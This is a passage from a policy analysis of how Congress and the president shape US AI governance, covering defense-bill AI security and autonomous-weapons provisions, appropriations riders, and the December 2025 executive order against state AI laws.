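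Senator Jim Banks, who also pushed for the chip export measures, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 asking for a staff briefing on the steering committee within 60 days. Letters like this are one of the main ways Congress can keep such a project moving, because the AI sections, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, carry no penalty for a missed deadline. Congress also has stronger tools. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's fiscal 2027 draft would restrict some Pentagon officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

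In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office that leads the work on model assessment and sandboxes, calling it the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon said that the mission had not changed and that existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office has been less open since the change, and outside experts have urged it to share more with the public, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

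The next test will be the steering committee's report, which is due four weeks after Democrats take control of Congress. It will therefore go to committees with new chairs, who can hold hearings on the report or on the failure to deliver it.

### How far contract terms reach

Section 1513 could affect AI developers more than any other part of the 2026 act. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI systems. The framework must address threats such as insiders who steal or sabotage a model, tampering by adversaries, and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The Pentagon must then apply the practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI.

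The Defense Department would normally impose such a requirement by amending its procurement regulations, known as DFARS. Contracting officers would put the new clause in their contracts, and a developer that signed one would have to comply. The clause could also require the developer to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. A company that falsely claimed to comply could lose the contract and face a fraud suit. Congress can therefore put requirements on a private company without passing a law that regulates AI companies, and the Armed Services committees can write the provision without much help from the committees that oversee technology.

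These terms can also have effects outside the Pentagon. A developer usually sells versions of the same model to many customers. A thief could copy and run the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer has to guard them for the Pentagon, it also protects the versions its other customers use, unless it keeps a separate copy on a military network and secures only that one.

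The section gives the Pentagon wide discretion to amend the regulations "or take other similar action", but requires it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Hegseth has already indicated that he favors speed. A January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The only date they list for the section is for a status update to Congress, so the framework itself could take years.

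The ban on foreign products works the same way. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and certain other foreign products, and bars contractors from using them in their defense work. Contractors can still use DeepSeek for other customers, and the ban does not affect the general public. Congress went further in the fiscal 2019 defense bill, which targeted equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Agencies generally may not sign a contract with a company that relies on the banned equipment anywhere in its own systems, even if it uses the equipment only for work unrelated to the government. A similar rule for AI would force many companies to choose between a foreign model and their federal contracts.

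Senators are considering other conditions for fiscal 2027. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which reproduces the Senate draft, lists sections on biosecurity requirements for AI models that the Pentagon buys and on insider threats at large AI contractors. The draft would also restrict shareholder payments by contractors that do not submit a plan for increasing production, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. Congress could likewise make contracts depend on how a company tests its AI models.

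Contract terms are still more limited than a general law would be. A developer can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon, whereas California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers whether or not the state is a customer. The Pentagon can also choose not to enforce its terms, and a member of the public harmed by a model would generally have no claim under them.

Large developers can bargain, too. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms, mainly over the company's objections to how the military might use its technology, according to Defense One (2026). Congress could settle such a dispute by limiting the Pentagon's use of AI in law, and several senators proposed such limits in June.

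### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was last rewritten in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to control the weapon or approve each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that a person might assess the situation and decide to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

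The directive requires two reviews of most new autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the system. Before the military uses it, the under secretaries for acquisition and for policy and the vice chairman must approve it. If there is an urgent military need, any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

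Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Earlier acts also required the Pentagon to report to Congress. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves.

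These laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it is doing, but they do not limit what it does. The department also does not have to send another notice if a waiver runs past its expected end date, so an urgent exception could last for years without Congress hearing about it again.

A defense secretary is free to rewrite the directive itself, and the June 5 memorandum ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year. If the Pentagon met that deadline, the policy has changed since the House and Senate committees wrote their drafts.

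### The House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027

Both chambers' drafts address the directive, but in very different ways. The House text would order the Pentagon to update its policy within a year but would let it decide most of the content. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains the version a subcommittee wrote in May, which lists the topics the new policy must cover, including testing, audit records and ways for operators to override a system. Phrases such as "combat-effective" and "operationally responsive" qualify many of these requirements, and the Pentagon would not have to pause any current program while it wrote the policy.

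The House draft is broader than the directive in one respect. It covers the weapons themselves and also AI systems that recommend or influence decisions about using force, such as a program that suggests targets to a human officer. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

The Senate committee's draft would write the rules on autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements for the systems. Operators must be able to supervise a system and shut it down. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected targets. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses.

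The draft would also bar the military from using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. It would ban using AI to monitor or track people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban using AI in choosing nuclear targets.

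Most of this text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8. The draft also uses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", which appears in another Democratic Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Republicans on the committee accepted the language, perhaps partly because it also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

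The Coons–Reed bill shows how hard the central phrase is to define. It sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels measure how dangerous a failure would be. A Level 1 weapon would pose little or no risk to people if it failed, and a Level 2 weapon a moderate to high risk. The bill does not explain how much human involvement either level requires, so the Pentagon would still have to interpret what counts as appropriate judgment under the ban on using lethal force without it. The bill's ban on surveillance has a similar weakness, because it exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law".

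The bill would require reviews similar to the directive's. The under secretary for research would approve a system before development and again before use, consulting the vice chairman the second time. The Pentagon could keep the other signatures the directive now requires, but the law would not mandate them. Each approval would last three years, and close variants of an approved system would not need their own. The bill exempts several categories, including mines and supervised systems that stop sudden or massed attacks by striking equipment such as incoming missiles.

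Another exemption covers weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defense secretary could exempt one after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless any of the four congressional defense committees objected within 30 days. A committee's power to block the exemption is probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, which a single committee cannot do. The Pentagon could treat an objection as advice, leaving the exemption with no outside check.

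### What a statute would change

Writing a policy into law makes it harder to reverse. The 2026 act wrote all or parts of 15 of Trump's executive orders into law, according to the House Armed Services Committee. If the Senate's autonomous-weapons text became law, neither a defense secretary nor a president could remove its requirements without Congress.

The Pentagon would also lose some flexibility. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not address the directive's waiver process. A deputy secretary generally cannot use a department policy to waive a requirement in a statute, so the Pentagon might have to delay an urgently needed weapon or argue that the old waiver power survived. They suggest that Congress keep some power to waive the rules and have a detailed law expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers have to revisit the subject.

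Enforcement would still depend mostly on Congress. A soldier or civilian would struggle to get a court to decide whether the Pentagon had used enough human judgment. The draft relies instead on the Pentagon's independent testing office to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, and the NDAA cannot restore the money by itself. Without enough testers, the reviews could become a formality even if the law required them.

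The Senate committee approved its bill 18–9, but the negotiators on the December package can keep the Senate's rules, choose the House's order to rewrite the policy, or drop both. If they drop both, the Pentagon can still change the directive on its own.

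## Appropriations riders and their limits

Agencies need money from the annual spending bills to do most of what other laws require. Congress can therefore make policy through appropriations riders that refuse to fund an activity. A rider can stop a federal agency's activity within days of becoming law, but it gives Congress little control over AI companies.

### What counts as a rider

A typical rider begins with the words "None of the funds" and names something the agency may not spend money on. Congressional rules call this a limitation. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno 2023) defines a limitation as a provision that restricts the amount, purpose or availability of money without changing existing law. It can ban spending on a purpose or cap it. Congress can do this because it has no obligation to fund everything it has authorized. Officials who spend money against a rider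 generally violate the Antideficiency Act, which forbids them to spend money Congress has not provided.

Spending packages also contain report language, grant conditions and entire unrelated statutes, and people often call all of these riders.

The appropriations committees publish reports or explanatory statements with their bills, telling agencies how they want the money used. This **report language** is not law. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI items in the package that Congress passed in February 2026, and nearly all of them are in the explanatory statements. The statements direct the Treasury to report on its use of AI in enforcing sanctions, and the White House budget office to write guidance on preparing agency data for AI. They encourage the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on jobs. The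 only listed item in the law itself orders the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to study wearable medical devices.

Agencies usually follow the language in committee reports even though it isn't binding by itself, because the same committees will write their next budget. A bill can make part of a report binding by referring to it. *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House's fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce and Justice departments and science agencies, would require NIST, the federal standards agency, to spend about $275 million on projects listed in a table in the committee's report.

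A grant condition sets out what a recipient must do in return for federal money, as the 2025 moratorium's condition on broadband grants would have done. A rider bars an agency from spending money on specified things. H.R. 8845 contains both. One section requires grant recipients to certify that none of the money will go to people with a financial interest in the recipient. Another bars agencies from awarding grants of more than $5 million to applicants that have not certified that they filed their tax returns.

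A spending package can include full statutes that are unrelated to the funding. The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law as part of a package that funded the government for fiscal 2021. It set up an AI center at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, and ordered the White House budget office to issue rules on how agencies use AI. The 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market passed as part of a $95 billion package of mostly foreign aid. The House had already passed a similar standalone bill, but the Senate had not taken it up.

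The TikTok law threatens app stores with fines of $5,000 per user, and no rider could do that. It has no expiration date either.

### The rules against policy in spending bills

House Rule XXI prohibits "legislation" in the regular spending bills, meaning text that changes existing law. Senate Rule XVI applies a similar ban to amendments. Both allow limitations, which prohibit spending but leave existing law unchanged. A limitation may not give officials new duties, change how much discretion they have or make the money depend on a future event. If a member raises a point of order, the sponsor must show that the text meets these tests.

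An amendment's wording can decide whether it is allowed. Saturno describes an amendment to the fiscal 1910 bill for coastal fortifications that required all materials to be made in America. The chair ruled it out of order because it told officials what to do. The sponsor then rewrote it to say that no money could be spent except on American goods, and the chair allowed it.

Party leaders can get around these rules fairly easily. For at least two decades the House has brought most spending bills to the floor under terms that waive nearly all points of order. Rule XXI also exempts some provisions that cut spending, and it does not cover continuing resolutions. In the Senate, a sponsor can argue that an amendment is germane to policy text the House has already put in the bill, and the Senate decides by majority vote. The Senate has no rule against policy in a conference report on a spending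 bill. Once enacted, a provision has full legal force even if it broke the rules.

The rules are a bigger obstacle for members acting alone. A representative offering a new limitation on the House floor may have to wait until the end of the bill, when the majority leader can move to stop taking amendments. Members who want an AI rider therefore have a better chance if they get it into the committee's text.

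### Two sample riders

No member has proposed either of the riders below. The first assumes that the Commerce Department has issued a rule requiring AI developers to report safety incidents:

> None of the funds in this Act may be used to enforce the Commerce Department rule titled "Safety Incident Reports for Advanced AI Models."

This would very probably count as a proper limitation. The House has allowed riders against specific rules since at least the 1940s, if the text identifies the rule precisely. Commerce staff could not investigate or fine a developer that failed to report, but developers would still have a legal duty to follow the rule. Once the rider expired, the department could resume enforcement. It could probably also pursue violations from the years in between, since the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, so a cautious company might keep reporting.

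A drafter could make the rider much stronger by adding the words "or defend", which H.R. 8845 uses against several gun regulations. The same bill funds the Justice Department, whose lawyers represent Commerce in court. If a developer sued to overturn the reporting rule, they could not spend money defending it. A court could then strike the rule down permanently, even though the rider lasted only a year.

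The second rider would put pressure on states:

> None of the funds in this Act for economic development grants may go to any recipient in a State that enforces a law regulating artificial intelligence models.

The House has long allowed riders that deny money to a class of recipients. But this rider, which denies money to states that regulate AI models, would require Commerce officials to examine every state's laws and decide which ones regulate the models. No existing law gives them that job, so a member could have the rider struck for imposing a new duty, unless the House waived its rule against doing so. The drafters could avoid the problem by naming the states.

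The rider would also put little money at risk. H.R. 8845 provides $256.5 million for these grants, or about $5 million per state if the department divided them evenly, and California would not give up its AI laws for that amount. A rider on highway or education money would put far more pressure on states, but many more members would object to it. The Supreme Court also said in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that conditions on grants to states should relate to the purpose of the money, and AI rules have little to do with projects such as building an industrial park.

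### Why a rider can hardly create a licensing system

A licensing system for AI developers would need a law forbidding companies to train certain models without permission, an office to review applications, and penalties. A rider can't provide any of these because it only restricts how the government spends federal money. It doesn't apply to a private company training a model with its own money.

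The approach that saved the American-goods amendment works only where the government is the customer. Congress could forbid agencies to buy AI models from any developer that has not passed a specified safety test. The House allowed a similar rider in the early 1970s that barred purchases from suppliers that paid any employee more than a set amount. But as with Pentagon contract terms, a developer could avoid the AI rider by giving up federal sales. The rider would also require that someone already be running the test.

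A rider has much more power over a licensing system that already exists. Exporters need a license from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. If Congress barred the department from spending money to approve those licenses, it would in effect ban the exports, because staff could not issue the licenses and selling without one is a crime. H.R. 8845 takes this approach to Cuba by forbidding the use of its funds to license exports to the Cuban military. The chip bills that senators want in the defense bill would last longer and be more precise, but a one-sentence rider could cut off sales for a year.

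Riders can also protect states from the federal government. Since December 2014, one has barred the Justice Department from using its money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants could use the rider to stop their prosecutions if they had fully complied with state law. The judges warned that marijuana remained illegal under federal law and that Congress could restore the money at any time, after which the government could prosecute people for what they had done while the rider was in force. If only a rider protected a state AI law, Congress could likewise end that protection at any time.

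### When a rider outlasts its fiscal year

GAO presumes that a provision in a spending bill expires at the end of the fiscal year the bill covers, unless its language or nature makes clear that Congress meant it to be permanent. The clearest sign is what GAO calls words of futurity, such as "hereafter". In 2002 a federal appeals court also read "each fiscal year thereafter" as making a provision permanent.

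Drafters often use the phrase "this or any other Act", which extends a rider to money from other laws during the same year. A rider limited to "this Act" does not affect money that Congress provided through reconciliation or in earlier laws, such as the original BEAD grants. GAO does not accept the phrase "this or any other Act" by itself as evidence that a rider is permanent.

A provision can also be permanent without any of the usual words. In *B-277719* (1997), GAO considered a provision that barred certain federal rules from taking effect until a later act of Congress expressly authorized them. GAO concluded that the provision was permanent because the ban would end only when Congress passed that later act.

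A limitation is supposed to restrict only the money in its bill. A rider that also covers later years looks like legislation, so any House member can object to it unless the House has waived its rule against legislating in spending bills. H.R. 8845 nonetheless uses "herein or hereafter" in several gun provisions. An AI rider that included "hereafter" could last for decades, and most members might never notice that it differed from the temporary riders around it.

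### The Wolf amendment

The Wolf amendment shows that a temporary rider can also last a long time. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, got it into law in April 2011. Congress has renewed it every year since, including after Wolf left in January 2015.

The current version, in H.R. 8845, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using the bill's money to work bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorizes the work. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. The agencies can make an exception if, after consulting the FBI, they certify that the activity will not transfer sensitive technology or knowingly involve officials with a direct role in human rights violations. They must send the certification to Congress at least 30 days before the activity.

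The Wolf amendment's reference to a later law resembles the wording that GAO found permanent in 1997. But the amendment restricts only funds "made available by this Act", so Congress has to repeat it. That has been easy, because the committees normally start from the previous year's text, which already includes the ban. A member who wants to end it has to persuade colleagues to take it out and then defend the change against accusations of being soft on China.

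The rider has affected activities that its text doesn't cover. In 2013 NASA officials turned away Chinese scientists who wanted to attend a conference on distant planets, until Wolf pointed out that the ban covered only bilateral activities. Officials could face discipline for spending money illegally but are not punished for cooperating too little, so agencies have reason to be cautious.

Enforcement against the White House has been weak. In 2011 GAO found that the White House science office had violated the ban by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. The Justice Department had advised that the ban was unconstitutional where it interfered with the president's power to conduct diplomacy, and the office faced few consequences.

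The science office helps set federal AI policy, so the rider restricts the office's cooperation with China on AI safety research as well as on space. The rider does not cover the State Department, which gets its money from a different bill. A president who wanted AI talks with China could have the State Department lead them.

### How continuing resolutions carry riders forward

A continuing resolution keeps existing riders in force without repeating them. The current one, printed in the Congressional Record for September 1, 2026, funds agencies under the same "authority and conditions" as their fiscal 2026 spending laws, and those conditions include the riders. Congress can drop a rider by listing its section number, and this resolution excludes a few provisions that way.

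Riders can remain in force through several continuing resolutions in a row. Stopgap funding from November 2025 to January 2026 continued the terms of the fiscal 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*. That law was a full-year continuing resolution that mostly repeated fiscal 2024 terms. A rider that Congress wrote for fiscal 2024 could therefore still bind an agency almost two years later without another separate vote.

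The current resolution also keeps new policies out. It generally bars agencies from using its money to start projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, such as a new AI testing program. A new rider in one of the pending fiscal 2027 bills has no effect until Congress passes that bill or copies the text into a stopgap.

Congress sometimes adds a rider to a stopgap. In August 2026 Senate negotiators included one blocking a Trump administration rule that would require senior political appointees to approve federal grants. The rider would last only as long as the stopgap, "ensuring another fight in December", according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Stopgaps can also carry other laws. The current one extends the legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends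 key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Those protections will expire with it on December 11 unless Congress extends them again.

### The AI riders of 2025 and 2026

Few riders in the fiscal 2026 and 2027 bills concern AI. The one that got furthest is aimed at a Medicare pilot program called WISeR. Since January 1, 2026, Medicare patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and Medicare invited them to use AI. The companies can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay for a procedure, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. A human clinician must review every denial, but early in 2026 Medicare officials confronted four of the six companies over problems including backlogs and patterns of denials.

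The House Appropriations Committee unanimously adopted a rider against Medicare's WISeR pilot on September 9, 2025, before the pilot started, according to Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Negotiators left the rider out of the final fiscal 2026 law. The committee tried again on June 9, 2026, in the fiscal 2027 health bill. Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* quotes the new text as covering funds "in this Act or any other Act". The words "any other Act" matter because the 2010 health care law separately funds the Medicare office that runs the pilot.

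Five weeks later, Senate Republicans voted along party lines to defeat a separate Democratic attempt to end the pilot (Olsen 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). House Republicans had opposed the pilot in committee, but there the rider was one line in a bill that negotiators would rewrite anyway. A vote to end the pilot outright would have been a clearer break with the administration. The pilot was still running in November.

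Even this rider is only partly about AI. It would block advance approval in traditional Medicare whether software or a nurse reviewed the requests.

Maxine Waters, a California Democrat, offered the most direct AI rider in January 2026. Her *Amendment to the Financial Services and General Government and National Security* (Waters, 2026) proposed that no money in two of the fiscal 2026 bills be used "to preempt State law with respect to the regulation of artificial intelligence". Pagano and colleagues list nothing like it in the final package. It is also hard to say which expenditures count as preempting a state law. The amendment did not cover the bill that funds the Justice Department, which would bring any federal lawsuit against a state.

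Two other fiscal 2027 provisions concern AI but don't forbid anything. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set aside $500,000 for the Treasury to test AI in sanctions enforcement. The House defense spending bill would require scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026). Congress had not finished either bill by the end of November.

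H.R. 8845 covers the Commerce Department, which does much of the government's civilian work on AI. The bill's general provisions include riders on firearms, abortion and oyster restoration, but no provision in sections 507 to 593 mentions AI. The most likely reason is that there are few federal AI regulations for a rider to target, whereas the gun riders target particular federal regulations. Members who want to regulate AI companies need a law that imposes duties, which a rider can't do. Members who only want information from an agency can request it in report language, without having to defend a provision against a point of order.

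More AI riders would probably follow if an agency began regulating developers, or if the administration did more to challenge state AI laws. Democrats will write the House's spending bills starting in January, and H.R. 8845 offers them a better model than the Waters amendment. One section of H.R. 8845 bars using the bill's money to sue states over laws restricting abortion. If "abortion" were replaced with "artificial intelligence," the section would keep the Justice Department from suing California over SB 53.

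House Democrats could pass that rider by themselves, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expects a continuing resolution lasting until February or March. The new Congress would then have to settle the rest of the year's funding under threat of another shutdown, which may give Democrats a chance to bargain for the rider. Any rider they won would normally expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it.

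## Executive orders against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on overriding state AI laws in the defense bill, Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court, the Commerce Department to deny broadband money to states with such laws, and two regulatory commissions to look for ways to preempt them. A year later, no court is known to have struck down a state AI law on the grounds suggested in the order, and no state is known to have lost a grant because of one.

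### Where an order gets its force

Federal officials generally have to follow an executive order. It binds people outside the executive branch only if the Constitution or a statute gave the president the power to make that rule. A president can order agencies to test the AI models they buy, because the president runs the agencies, but needs authority from a law to make a company that sells nothing to the government test its models.

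The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which compares what the president did with what Congress wanted. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization. If Congress has not addressed the matter, the president's power is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. A president who acts against Congress's wishes has the least power and can rely only on the president's own powers under the Constitution.

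Congress does not change the law by rejecting a bill, so the defeat of the moratorium does not prove that Congress wanted states to regulate AI. But the Court's main opinion in *Youngstown* mentioned that Congress had refused in 1947 to adopt seizure as a way of settling strikes.

The Supremacy Clause, the basis for preempting state laws, does not mention presidential orders. President George W. Bush told state courts in a memorandum to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, as an international court had required. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Bush that power. An order can override state law if a statute authorizes it. In 1974 the Court let an order on federal labor relations override Virginia's libel law, because Congress had authorized the president to regulate federal employees.

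Each part of Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), instructs an official to use a power that the official is supposed to have already, so the order's legality depends on those powers. No part of it declares a state law invalid.

### The litigation task force

Section 3 gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The attorney general created it a day early in a one-page Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

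The order's section on the task force cites no statute and hardly needs one, because federal law already puts the attorney general in charge of the government's lawsuits. The strongest objection is that the president's policy isn't law, so a state AI law can conflict with it without breaking any rule a judge could enforce. The task force still has to find a conflict with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed few AI rules.

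The first case was in Colorado, the only state the order criticizes by name. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to guard against discrimination by software used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, and the federal government asked to join the suit two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting software meant to increase diversity.

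This argument did not involve interstate commerce, the first ground listed in the order. A civil rights statute that lets the attorney general join private suits over equal protection may explain the choice.

No judge ruled on the claim. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court decided on xAI's request to block the act. Both sides had asked for a delay because legislators might change the act, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the legislature was already reconsidering the act, so it is hard to tell how much difference the federal government made.

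The department played a smaller part in a Minnesota case. Since August 1, 2026, Minnesota has barred websites and apps from letting users create fake nude images of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. A platform can be liable even if it did not know what its users were doing. xAI sued on free speech grounds. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

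On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification". He found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling is weaker support for state AI laws than that phrase suggests, because Frank relied mainly on the fact that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law to sue, and he did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed on the day of the ruling, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

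### The list of "onerous" laws

Section 4 of the order gave the commerce secretary until March 11, 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. The evaluation had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order cites a statute on the duties of NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs BEAD. Those duties include advising the president on telecommunications and information policy.

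That is probably enough authority to publish a report. The list would not change any state's law, but other parts of the order depend on it. A state on the list would lose access to some of its BEAD money, and publication would start the communications commission's deadline to act. The order does not define "onerous", so a state that lost money could argue that Commerce had chosen arbitrarily, and federal courts can overturn arbitrary agency decisions.

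There is little sign that the list has had any effect. In late April, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted the March deadline but did not mention a published list. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 account of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws, does not mention one either.

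The category for disclosure laws could cover California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Early evidence from the courts favors the states. A federal judge refused to block a different California law that requires companies to disclose what they used to train their models. xAI appealed, and California told the appeals court that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

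### Broadband money and other grants

Section 5 is the part most likely to hurt a state directly. About $21 billion of BEAD's $42.45 billion was left over after the Trump administration changed the program's rules in 2025 to favor cheaper projects. Officials call this money non-deployment funds because states do not need it for their planned networks. The order directed Commerce to issue a notice, also by March 11, making states with listed AI laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". An even split among the 56 recipients would give each $375 million.

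The order relies on the BEAD statute, which lets NTIA set requirements for the program and approve some uses of the money. The strongest objection is that Congress controls spending and the conditions on it, and an agency can add only the conditions that Congress allows. The statute divides the money by a formula, based mostly on how many homes and businesses lack broadband service, and does not mention AI laws. The Senate voted in 2025 to remove a similar condition from the budget bill, so the administration would have trouble arguing that Congress wanted one.

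Trump has lost a similar case. In 2017 he ordered officials to deny federal grants to cities and counties that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that the president could not impose that condition without Congress. Government lawyers had argued that the order was harmless because it applied only where the law allowed, but the judges rejected this because the order would then have had almost no effect. The government could make the same argument based on the phrase "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and courts could reject it again.

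The condition's timing is also a problem. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981) that states must be able to see the conditions on federal money clearly when they decide whether to accept it, and states joined BEAD years before anyone proposed a condition about AI. The order tries to connect the condition to the purpose of the money, as *South Dakota v. Dole* requires, by telling Commerce to explain in the notice how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction. The link is weak, because a state rule on chatbots, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable.

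The money was also in some legal doubt. GAO found that NTIA had made a procedural error in its 2025 rule changes. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule* (2025), a law firm's note to investors, describes the error as a failure to submit the changes to Congress. NTIA would probably also have to submit a notice on AI laws to Congress, which could vote to overturn it by simple majority in both chambers, though Trump could veto the result.

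So far NTIA has mostly delayed. On March 6 it said it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding, State AI* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would get to keep the money. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* later found it still unclear how the department would enforce the condition on AI laws. Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that NTIA said in September that some of the $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and that further guidance was not coming right away. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the money.

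The delay may give the administration some of what it wanted. A legislature considering an AI bill has to guess whether the bill could cost the state hundreds of millions of dollars, and the state can't easily challenge a decision before it is made.

The most visible fight over BEAD conditions has been about state laws on subjects other than AI. California accepted its $1.4 billion grant in November 2026 but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic, and its rules on which phone companies must serve everyone in their area. Advocacy groups had urged the state to turn down the money because they feared the terms would override state regulations. California's objections did not change NTIA's position, according to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. If the dispute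 reaches a court, it could settle much of what the agency may demand on AI.

Section 5 also told every agency to consider whether it could put conditions on its discretionary grants, for which officials choose the recipients. A state with a conflicting AI law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. This is milder than the 2025 Senate compromise, under which a state could not have returned the money and resumed enforcement.

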